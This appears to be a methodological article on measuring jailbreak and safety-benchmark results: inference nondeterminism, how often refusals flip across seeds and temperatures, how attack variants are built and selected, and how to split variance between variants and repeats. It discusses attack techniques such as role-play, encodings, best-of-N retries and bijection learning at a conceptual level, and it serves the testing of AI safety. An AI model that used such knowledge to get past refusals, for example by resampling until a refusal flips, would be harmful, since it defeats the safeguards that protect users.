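To test this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical, which is strong evidence that the batch caused the differences in that experiment. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the rewritten operations, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for SGLang, a program for running downloadable models.

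Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding and the common 16-bit number format BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the text of more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers differed between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point. Most of the differences in text evidently didn't change the final result, which is all that a success rate depends on.

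The same model's accuracy varied far more on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 hard problems, with a standard deviation of 9 points. A 32-bit format removed that variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also reduced the standard deviation across six set-ups to below half a point by averaging 64 runs per problem in BF16 at a temperature of 0.7. An average over many random runs can therefore be more reproducible than a single run at temperature 0.

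### What testers can still control

Testers who download a model and run it themselves can set the temperature and seed, and can use a deterministic mode if the software has one. Companies that host models give testers much less control. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the temperature whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so testers can't set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off.

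Anthropic has similar restrictions. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature and two settings that limit sampling to the most probable tokens. The AWS page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that model. Anthropic already rejected non-default temperatures on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Setting a seed doesn't guarantee identical answers either. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting in Chat Completions, the company's older interface, that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". Each reply carries a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI updates its server configuration, which may happen a few times a year. Answers can differ even when the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft warns that allowing longer outputs generally makes them less repeatable,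 even with a seed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the company has marked the setting as deprecated and that its newer interface, Responses, has no seed setting.

Testers cannot reduce the randomness of many leading models by setting the temperature to 0, as earlier studies did. They can only measure it by running each prompt several times. These runs at least test the model with the same settings that other users get. The runs should be close together, because if months pass between them, a difference in the answers may be due to the company updating the model.

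### How often does a refusal change?

A new wording matters to a safety test only if it changes the verdict. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often that happens in four downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

The test used 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen submitted them without a system prompt or any adversarial technique. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. The judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

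A request "flips" if its answers do not all get the same label. Over all 20 answers, the share of requests that flipped ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Those answers differ in temperature as well as seed, however. The flip rates for five seeds at one temperature come from true repeats:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
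| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Higher temperatures made the labels less stable, as one would expect from the softmax formula, but did not increase compliance. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that answers at that setting may have been less coherent and so failed to address the request.

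Flip rates also depend on the number of runs. A request that a model refuses 95% of the time has a 23% chance of a mixed result in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty. A study with more repeats will therefore report more flips from the same model.

Many of the flips were between neighbouring labels. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped over the 20 answers. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an attack success rate, which allows only two outcomes.

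The unstable requests were concentrated among those for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One request for copyrighted material got two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. Larsen attributes this to the models having no clear line between acceptable and harmful answers on this topic.

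The figures by topic do not quite match the totals by model. Including the 20% of misinformation requests that were unstable, they imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total for any one model is about 125. The categories may overlap, or Larsen may have pooled the models differently. Neither would explain such a large gap between copyright and the other topics, so a benchmark without copyright requests would probably show fewer flips.

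### How far can one run mislead?

Larsen used a larger Llama model to judge answers from Llama 3.1 8B, then compared the label of a single run with the most common label over many runs. A single run agreed with the majority of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Agreement with the majority of five answers at the same temperature fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0, so Larsen advises more runs at higher temperatures. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of a single run, because that run is counted in the majority.

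Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This danger is much smaller for an average over 876 requests than for a single prompt, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel out. If a tenth of the requests each had a 50% chance of compliance and the rest never changed, the overall compliance rate would have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The danger is greater for a technique with only five prompts, each run once, because a single flip moves its score by 20 percentage points.

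Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. In 454 combinations of a request and a model, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts to get the first success was two. A median of two means that the model complied in at least half of its answers in about half of these combinations, so it is a poor guide to requests that a model almost always refuses.

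### Flips that come from the judge

Some of the instability came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which labeled the answers at its default temperature of 1.0. When five answers to the same request match character for character, any difference between their labels must come from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical answers to 643 requests (73.4%) and Qwen 2.5 to 154 (17.6%). The judge gave mixed labels to one of Llama's identical sets and nine of Qwen 2.5's.

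The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, and may have caused many more. If it were equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's answers, it would have produced about 51 mixed results on its own. This estimate is rough, because requests with identical answers may not be typical. Larsen could not make the same check for Gemma 3 or for Qwen 3, which had the highest flip rate at temperature 0.

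### Adversarial prompts and larger models

Larsen's rates may not apply to adversarial prompts, which Larsen did not test. Within each model, requests that the model complied with more often were also less stable. A technique that raises a request's chance of success from 1% to 30% makes mixed results much more likely. Requests with several sentences were also somewhat less stable, and many adversarial prompts are long. Both findings suggest that adversarial prompts would flip more often than plain requests, although a technique that works almost every time would make the results more stable again.

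Larsen also leaves open whether larger models are as unstable, and the evidence about them is indirect. The Feynman experiment shows that text varies even in a model with 235 billion parameters, but it did not test refusals. In the letter-counting experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, outcomes varied between runs when reasoning was off, but when it was set to high, nearly every answer was right, which left little room for variation. On the much harder AIME problems, Yuan and colleagues found that small reasoning models were less steady than models without reasoning. Reasoning can evidently make outcomes more or less stable, depending on the task, and none of these experiments shows how it affects the stability of refusals.

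Studies of repeated attacks do not settle this either. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful request its own success probability and treats every attempt as an independent draw. Each attempt includes a newly generated adversarial prompt, a new answer and a new verdict from the judge. If the fifth attempt succeeds after four failures, the cause could be better wording, chance variation in the attacked model's answers or variation in the judge's verdicts. Feng and colleagues combine the three because they want to predict the attacker's overall chance of success.

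## What may change between two variants of one technique?

Two repeats of a prompt differ only in the model's random draws. Two variants can differ in whatever the benchmark's author decided to alter, and that decision affects what their results mean. An author can change four things:

| What changes | Example | What a difference in success then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base request | The same role-play asks for a different sentence | How much depends on what the prompt asks for |
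| Wording | The same story appears in other words | How much depends on phrasing |
| Structure or format | The request moves from the end of the prompt to the middle, or into a list | How much depends on layout |
| Parameters | Hmong replaces Zulu, or one encoding replaces another | How well the model handles each language or encoding |

*Are You Human?* mixes these kinds of change. In the role-play techniques where Gressel and colleagues varied only the target sentence, such as an admission of being an AI, the variants put five requests in one wrapper, because the target sentence is the base request. The prompts meant to extract the conversation so far instead put roughly the same request in different structures.

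A new language or encoding counts as a new technique. Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Hmong are three techniques with five variants each; in another benchmark, they might have been one technique with fifteen. One combined technique differs from another only by some added rules about style.

The spread among five variants therefore means different things for different techniques. Suppose a model has learned to recognise a famous role-play story and refuses any request that comes with it. All five variants fail and the technique looks consistently weak, although the same story might still work in new words, which none of the variants tests. If two of the five conversation-extracting prompts succeed, that technique looks inconsistent, but perhaps only because its variants differ in something that affects the model.

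### When can variants be averaged?

If a technique has $K$ variants $v_1, \dots, v_K$, their average success probability is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(v_k).$$

This number always describes those $K$ prompts. It also estimates how well the technique works on prompts that nobody has written yet, provided that the variants are a fair sample of such prompts and are exchangeable. Variants are exchangeable if, before the test, there is no reason to expect one to do better than another, so swapping their labels would make no difference. One variant may still succeed in 90% of runs and another in 10%, as long as nothing in the design indicated beforehand which would do better.

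In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires exchangeable variants to measure the same thing. They must share the task or scoring rubric, the inserted test content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. Messing's statistical model also has separate terms for the test item and the prompt variant. By that distinction, the role-play variants above are five items with one prompt, while the conversation-extracting variants are closer to one item with five prompts.

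Messing used five prompts to present questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but excluded one because it did not meet the requirement of the same answer format. That prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off unfinished. Average accuracy with each of the other four was between 83.9% and 85.3%. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

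Messing tested exam questions and judges, not jailbreaks, so the list needs some care when applied to adversarial prompts. For example, some techniques work by dictating the answer format, which differs between techniques but has to stay the same across the variants of one technique.

In the MLCommons methodology of February 2026, Maple and colleagues give a complementary rule that variants should "capture structural diversity without altering category semantics". Together, the two rules let authors change the wording and structure of the surrounding text. Base requests can vary too, but it is best to put every request in every wrapper so that readers can separate the effect of the request from that of the wrapper. Languages and encodings also need separate treatment. If a tester already knows that a model reads Zulu better than Hmong, prompts in the two languages are not exchangeable.

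A variant that breaks the rule can still be useful as half of a pair. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested 16 models for deception with logic puzzles about who can contact whom. A language model rephrased the question in each of 1,000 puzzles but left the list of facts alone, and every tested model got the same rephrasings. Wu and colleagues also asked each question in reverse, which switched the correct answer between yes and no. A model that tends to say yes will do better on one version than the other, so the two are not exchangeable, but combining their results cancels that tendency.

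### How Brittlebench changes a prompt but not its meaning

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, developed a procedure for generating meaning-preserving changes automatically and checking them. They applied it to ordinary tests, such as MMLU, rather than to adversarial prompts. The changes fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Word manipulation | Typos, missing function words, extra spaces, merged or split words | A 50% chance of typos in each word; a 30% chance of merging or splitting |
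| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Five characters at each end |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase | – |
| Paraphrasing | New words, new sentence structure or a free rewording | Written by GPT-4o |

By their definition, a change preserves meaning if the question keeps the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. Changes of style are acceptable. The typo program does not change equations, because doing so could easily damage a question.

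Romanou and colleagues checked the four riskiest changes: typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. Three experts labelled 35 altered questions for each change on each of six benchmarks, and GPT-5 labelled 100. GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 cases, a preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures occurred where the logic depended on small words, for example when a split damaged the phrase "greater than" or when "of" disappeared from a statement about quantities.

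The 99.8% figure is probably too high. The experts agreed on whether a question was intact in 89% of cases, and in the rest at least one expert saw a fault. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 94% of cases. If it flagged as few of these questions as it did in the larger sample, the experts must have flagged about 6%. Damaged questions could then explain part of the accuracy lost to word manipulation. The worst such change lowered the downloadable models' accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on average.

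The experts rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. When scores are this uniform, agreement between raters is weak evidence that they read carefully. Romanou and colleagues therefore made about 5% of the sample deliberately bad paraphrases to check that the raters used the whole scale.

A benchmark of adversarial prompts could borrow most of this procedure, but a harmful request has no correct answer to preserve. One possible criterion is that the request should be the same once the wrapper is removed. Several of Brittlebench's changes are also attack techniques themselves. The MLCommons taxonomy lists character-level edits and paraphrases as jailbreaks, and adding a persona is a form of role-play. Adding typos to a role-play prompt may therefore combine two techniques instead of producing a new variant of one.

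### Too similar or too different

A variant can be so close to the original that it adds no information. Running five near-copies once each is effectively the same as running one prompt five times, so the spread in their results reflects randomness and shows almost nothing about the range of the technique.

Text similarity is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Romanou and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.962 (out of a maximum of 1) between the original questions and the altered ones, excluding paraphrases, yet some of the alterations lowered accuracy by several points. Repeated runs give better evidence, because near-copies have almost the same success rate as each other on every model.

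A variant can also change so much that it becomes another technique. For example, an author might add a persona to an encoded request to make it sound more natural. If the benchmark still files the prompt under encoding, the persona's effect counts towards the score for encoding. A variant that succeeds far more often than the others may have changed in this way, but legitimate variants can differ that much too.

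Blind relabelling is a more direct check. Someone who did not write the variants receives them unlabelled, shuffled with prompts from other techniques, and assigns each prompt to a technique. The labeller can use the labelling guide for the MLCommons taxonomy. Variants that the labeller assigns to a different technique need rewriting or a new label.

### Variants the model fails to understand

An encoded or heavily rearranged prompt may fail because the model cannot decipher the request. The judge then records a failed attack, and the model looks safer than it is.

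This may have happened in the first full run of the revised MLCommons benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and found that unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These models may have been robust, failed to interpret the altered prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. The judge may also have made errors.

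A harmless request in the same adversarial form helps separate these explanations. If the model answers the harmless version properly but refuses the harmful one, it understood the form and refused because of the content. A garbled answer to the harmless version suggests that the model did not understand the form, while a refusal means that it is reacting to the form.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes this control and an alternative, which is to give the harmful version to a model that willingly answers such requests. In both tests, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make answers worse. The problem is smaller for stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that putting harmless exam questions in adversarial form lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about a third, but lowered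 the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only about 8%.

The same variant can therefore be a fair test of one model and unreadable to another. Removing it from the benchmark would discard a real attack on the stronger model, so it is better to keep it and report each model's result on the harmless control.

### Variants kept because they worked

Authors may have more candidate variants than they need, and keeping the most successful ones changes what the score measures. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues tried the documented configurations of each attack on about 15 development requests and three models, then deliberately kept those with the highest success rates.

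Some of the success in such a trial is luck. Suppose that ten variants each have a 20% chance of success, and that someone tries each of them once on 15 requests. Each variant's score then has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Messing gives a formula for a similar case, in which a company tests $K$ versions of a model privately and publishes only the best score. The expected inflation is

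$$E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants the first factor is about 1.54, so the best one would appear to succeed about 36% of the time, even though it is no better than the others.

Maple and colleagues left the development requests out of the final benchmark, so this kind of luck does not affect their results. But because of the selection, their success rates still describe the strongest configurations they found, not typical ones. That suits a security test, because attackers also choose what works. It is less suited to comparing techniques, because an attack with twenty documented configurations has more chances to include a strong one than an attack with two.

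Replacing faulty prompts can also change the mix of attacks within a category. When an attack produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, Maple and colleagues substituted a prompt from a different attack in the same category. The number of prompts in the category stays the same, but prompts from attacks that are easy to apply can replace those from attacks that often produce faulty ones.

A record of rejected variants would let readers judge how much such choices matter. After its work on version 0.7, MLCommons called documented selection rules essential for avoiding bias. For version 1.0, it keeps detailed internal records but withholds operational details to prevent misuse and stop developers from training models on the test. Publishing the number of variants tried and rejected, with the reason for each rejection, would reveal little about how to carry out the attacks. Messing sets a good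 example in a note on the fifth MMLU prompt, identifying the excluded variant, explaining the exclusion and reporting how the result would have changed.

### Variants from a single author

Five variants by the same person may all reflect that person's idea of the technique. In the clustering test by Damianakis and Psounis, attack texts grouped more by the style of their benchmark than by technique. A model that resists one author's role-play prompts may therefore be vulnerable to someone else's.

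Language models have writing habits too. GPT-4o wrote all of Brittlebench's paraphrases and rated them alongside the experts. Even the worst type of paraphrase lowered the downloadable models' scores by at most 1.2 percentage points on average. Romanou and colleagues point out that the models may be robust to rewording, but that GPT-4o may also have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Dividing each technique's variants among several writers would help to settle this, because testers could then compare the average scores for each writer's variants.

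The problem is more serious when the model that writes the prompts is also under test. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B helped generate the prompts for one of the eleven attacks in the results and was also one of the eight models tested. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after the run. They calculated that if a share $R$ of the model's responses under attack were unsafe, leaving out the affected attack could lower that share by at most $(1-R)/10$, or 6 percentage points when $R$ is 40%. But this limit covers only that one attack, and Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the three models they used to choose configurations for all the other attacks.

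## Do several variants account for randomness?

Running five variants of a technique once each makes the average score less sensitive to randomness, but it does not show how much randomness there was. The variance of a test result comes partly from the choice of variant and partly from chance within each variant, and one run per variant cannot separate the two.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a technique has a large pool of variants, and variant $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$. A tester picks one variant at random, runs it once and records $Y = 1$ for a success or $Y = 0$ for a failure. If the average of $p_j$ over the pool is $m$, then $Y$ is 1 with probability $m$. The variance of $Y$, which is its average squared distance from $m$, is $m(1-m)$.

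The between-variant variance $V$ is the variance of the success probabilities themselves. The within-variant variance $W$ is the variance of the outcome when one variant runs repeatedly, averaged over the variants. With a bar for an average over the pool,

$$V = \overline{p_j^2} - m^2, \qquad W = \overline{p_j(1-p_j)} = m - \overline{p_j^2}.$$

The middle term cancels when the two are added:

$$V + W = m - m^2 = m(1-m).$$

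This is a case of the law of total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to ordinary benchmarks, with questions in place of variants. If a tester picks a variant at random and runs it twice, the chance that the two verdicts differ is $2W$. An inconsistent judge adds to $W$, whereas a judge that always misreads the replies to one variant changes $V$.

Now suppose that the tester draws $J$ variants and runs each of them $K$ times. If the draws and the runs are independent, the variance of the average score is

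$$\frac{V}{J} + \frac{W}{JK}.$$

Repeats reduce only the second term, because running a variant again gives no information about the variants the tester did not draw. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the average score and $m$.

### An example with five variants

If five variants with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 are typical of a large pool, the mean probability is $m = 0.4$ and the mean of the squares is 0.272. Then $V = 0.272 - 0.16 = 0.112$ and $W = 0.4 - 0.272 = 0.128$, which add up to $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Two runs of the same variant give different verdicts 26% of the time, compared with 48% for runs of two variants drawn separately.

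| Design | Runs | $V/J$ | $W/(JK)$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variant, run five times | 5 | 0.112 | 0.0256 | 0.37 |
| Five variants, run once each | 5 | 0.0224 | 0.0256 | 0.22 |
| Five variants, run twenty times each | 100 | 0.0224 | 0.0013 | 0.15 |
| One hundred variants, run once each | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

With only five runs, spreading them over five variants is much better than running one variant five times. A tester who ran only the 0.9 variant would see at least four successes 92% of the time and conclude that the technique was excellent, while one who ran only a 0.1 variant would most likely see none. Spreading the runs is never worse, whatever the values of $V$ and $W$, and the two designs are equally good only if all the variants have the same success probability.

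Multiplying the number of runs by twenty lowers the standard error only from 0.22 to 0.15, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having just five variants. Treating the 100 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.05, a third of the correct value. A hundred different variants would achieve a standard error of 0.05, but they would take more work to write.

### Why single runs cannot separate the two sources

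When a tester draws variants from the pool and runs each of them once, every outcome is a success with probability $m$, independently of the others. The number of successes therefore has the same distribution however $m(1-m)$ divides into $V$ and $W$. Three very different techniques can all have a mean of 0.4:

| Variants in the pool | $V$ | $W$ | Standard error, five variants run once | Typical change in the score if the same five run again |
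|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 40% of the time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| As in the example | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Two-fifths always succeed, the rest never do | 0.24 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

For each of these techniques, the chance of exactly two successes in five runs is 35%. Only running the same prompts again would distinguish them. The last technique would get the same score, while the first technique's score would typically change by about 30 percentage points.

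With at least two repeats per variant, a tester can estimate both parts. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of successes in the $K$ runs of variant $j$, then

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j), \qquad \hat V = s^2 - \frac{\hat W}{K},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the $J$ observed rates. The subtraction is necessary because chance makes the observed rates differ even when the true probabilities are equal. In the example with five repeats, chance adds 0.026 to the expected spread of the observed rates, for a total of 0.138. With $K = 1$, the formula for $\hat W$ divides by zero.

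The letter-counting experiment by Halimeh and colleagues has enough repeats for this calculation. GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered each of five questions 100 times and was correct 95, 0, 100, 99 and 90 times. If the five questions are treated as the whole pool, the variance is 0.149 between questions and 0.029 within them, so about five-sixths of the total came from differences between questions. These were separate questions rather than variants of one, but the arithmetic is the same. A single run of each would probably have given three or four correct answers, without showing that the model always failed one question and answered the others correctly at least 90% of the time.

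The five variants that Gressel and colleagues wrote for each technique average over randomness but do not measure it. In their pooled results, the variants may have mattered more for averaging over differences in how well the prompts were written. If each prompt ran once with every model, persona and persona version, each technique's overall score averages 180 conversations, so chance has little effect on it. But those conversations used only five prompts. If one of them was unusually well written and worked on most models, adding more models would not remove its advantage from the technique's score.

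### When the five variants are the whole target

The calculation so far treats the five variants as a sample from a larger pool, but sometimes only those five matter. A company might train its model to resist five prompts that are circulating online, and then want to know how often they still work. The choice of variants then adds no error, so the $V/J$ term disappears and the standard error is $\sqrt{W/(JK)}$. In the example, it is 0.16 with one run per variant and 0.036 with twenty.

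The standard error from the same 100 runs is therefore 0.036 for the success rate of those five prompts and 0.15 for the success rate of the technique. A claim such as "role-play succeeds 40% of the time" is about the technique, so the larger standard error applies.

Wang makes the same distinction for ordinary tests. If only a specific set of questions matters, as in a driving test whose questions are published in advance, measuring the variation between runs is enough. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability, so the choice of questions is also a source of error.

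Published error bars often leave out some sources of variation. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks for AI agents. Its published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

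### How large the two sources are in practice

Estimates of how much the prompt affects results on ordinary tasks differ widely. For most downloadable models, Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in results to changes in the prompt. Messing attributes less than 3% to prompts on MMLU, one of the exams Romanou and colleagues used.

The figures for repeats vary just as widely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle and attributed between 10.6% and 33.7% of the variance to repeats. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten reasoning methods and 12 models on six tasks and reported repeat effects of around 1%.

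| Measurement | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Share from prompts | Share from repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, mostly exams | Many altered versions | 1 | About 50%; over 25% for commercial models | Included in the share from prompts |
| Messing, MMLU | 4 | 8 | 2.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Messing, safety judging | 5 | 8 | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality of ideas | 10 | 100 | 36.4% | 10.6% |
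| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 10 | 100 | 4.2% | 33.7% |
| Potatmitis and colleagues, reasoning tasks | Not varied separately | 30 | – | 0.6% (models); 1.2% (methods) |

Much of the disagreement arises because the percentages are shares of different variances. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers, whereas Messing divides up the variance of the final average, in which most of the randomness has cancelled out. In the five-variant example, chance within variants makes up 53% of the variance of one outcome, but only 5% of the variance of the average when each variant runs twenty times.

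Messing's MMLU test used 4 prompts, 3 models, 3 temperatures and 8 repeats, which gave 288 answers to each question. Suppose that half the variance of a single answer came from differences between questions and half from chance. Averaging the 288 answers to each question would reduce the share due to chance from 50% to about 0.3%. Variation between repeats can therefore be large for single answers but negligible in a benchmark's final score.

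The two sets of prompts also differed in severity. Average accuracy varied by only 1.4 percentage points across Messing's four prompts. Some of the changes by Romanou and colleagues had much larger effects. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of about 22 points across six exams when each exam had the padding that hurt accuracy most. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question only once, the share of variation they attribute to prompts also includes variation between repeats, so they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompts themselves.

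In the safety test, Messing reworded the instructions to three judge models while keeping the 141 answers they judged fixed. The test therefore does not measure how much the behaviour of the four models that wrote the answers varies across prompts or repeated runs. Its main finding is that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how each judge responded to the wording accounted for another 12.4%.

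#### Where the randomness ends up

*ReasonBENCH* ran each combination of model, method and task 30 times and reported repeat effects of around 1%, but these appear to cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model gets different questions right in each run but about the same number overall, the repeat effect is close to zero even though its answers to individual questions are unstable. That instability would fall into the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for methods and 26.7% for models. The remainder may also contain other things, so it is not an estimate of $W$, but randomness could account for far more than 1%.

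Haase and colleagues measured repeats more directly, by running every prompt 100 times on every model. Differences between the 12 models accounted for 40.9% of the total variance in originality and 51.3% in the number of ideas. $V$ and $W$ describe a single model, so a fair comparison excludes those differences. Without them, repeats account for about 18% of the variance in originality and 69% in the number of ideas.

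Even with the same prompts, models and runs, the share depended heavily on what was scored. Haase and colleagues note that their prompts asked for better ideas but not for more of them, so it is unsurprising that the prompts had little effect on the count. The originality score was also averaged over all the ideas in a response, with a mean of nearly 50 ideas, which removes some of the variation between runs. A yes-or-no verdict on a single reply to an adversarial prompt has no such averaging, so the lower figure may be a poor guide to attack success.

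Their ten prompts also differed in more than wording. Four made minor changes to a baseline, such as a paraphrase or spelling errors, but five used different strategies, such as a creative persona or an instruction to avoid common ideas. In a benchmark of adversarial prompts, some of those changes would count as separate techniques. A broader definition of a variant generally increases $V$.

#### Wording, temperature and model

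Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models. They ran one wording with ten seeds to measure randomness, and compared 30 wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They added the standard deviations across seeds and across wordings, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, meaning the combined noise was larger than the typical difference between models.

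This ratio does not show how much of the noise came from each source. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately added the standard deviations to get an upper limit. Their total is up to 41% larger than the usual one, which is the square root of the summed variances, so the ratio would fall below 1 for some of the 49 combinations under the usual method.

For the downloadable models, they measured randomness at a temperature of 1.0 and the effect of wording at 0, so the two figures describe different settings. For the commercial models, they warn that their randomness figures are too low. They recorded no randomness for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, that model answered 25 of the 29 other wordings differently from the first. Because the recorded randomness was only a lower limit, some of those differences could be due to chance.

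Temperature can move variance from one source to the other without changing the average. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave 100 harmful requests to two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, under 49 combinations of sampling settings. They collected 49 answers to each request under each combination. The average chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded occasionally did.

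At an average success rate of 20%, the total variance is always $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If each request either always or never succeeds, as it would under deterministic decoding, all of that variance lies between requests. When a higher temperature moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1, some of the variance shifts to within requests. Chouldechova and colleagues do not report the two parts, but the shift they describe suggests that the split measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

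### What is known about adversarial prompts

Jailbreak researchers have rarely examined these questions. In the literature list of *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), only about 5% of the papers that report attack success rates test statistically whether those rates depend on variation in the prompt.

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez et al., 2025) has the most relevant design. The researchers had GPT-4o generate 384 different attacks and ran each one verbatim 50 times against a simulated application that also used GPT-4o. A third copy of the model judged the 19,200 results. All three ran at a temperature of 1.

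Most attacks had success rates near zero, but a second group succeeded much more often. If every attack had the same success probability, chance would rarely produce such different rates over 50 runs. The attacks therefore differed in strength, and a single run of each would have misrepresented many of the stronger ones.

Freenor and colleagues chose the number 384 with the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within five percentage points. That formula assumes one run per attack and a total variance of 0.25, the largest possible value of $m(1-m)$, so it already covers both $V$ and $W$. The 50 repeats were needed to estimate how often each attack works, and even then a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points. Freenor and colleagues do not report $V$ and $W$, though both could be calculated from their data. They treat the attacks as one group, so $V$ would include any differences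 between techniques. $W$ would also include any randomness in the judge's verdicts between runs.

Variation within a single technique can also be large. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of one attack, bijection learning, on the downloadable model Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, about five times the typical rate. With 100 requests per setting, each rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain most of the gap. But the settings changed the attack's parameters, such as the number of teaching examples, and not just its wording. The spread between reworded prompts with the same parameters could be much smaller.

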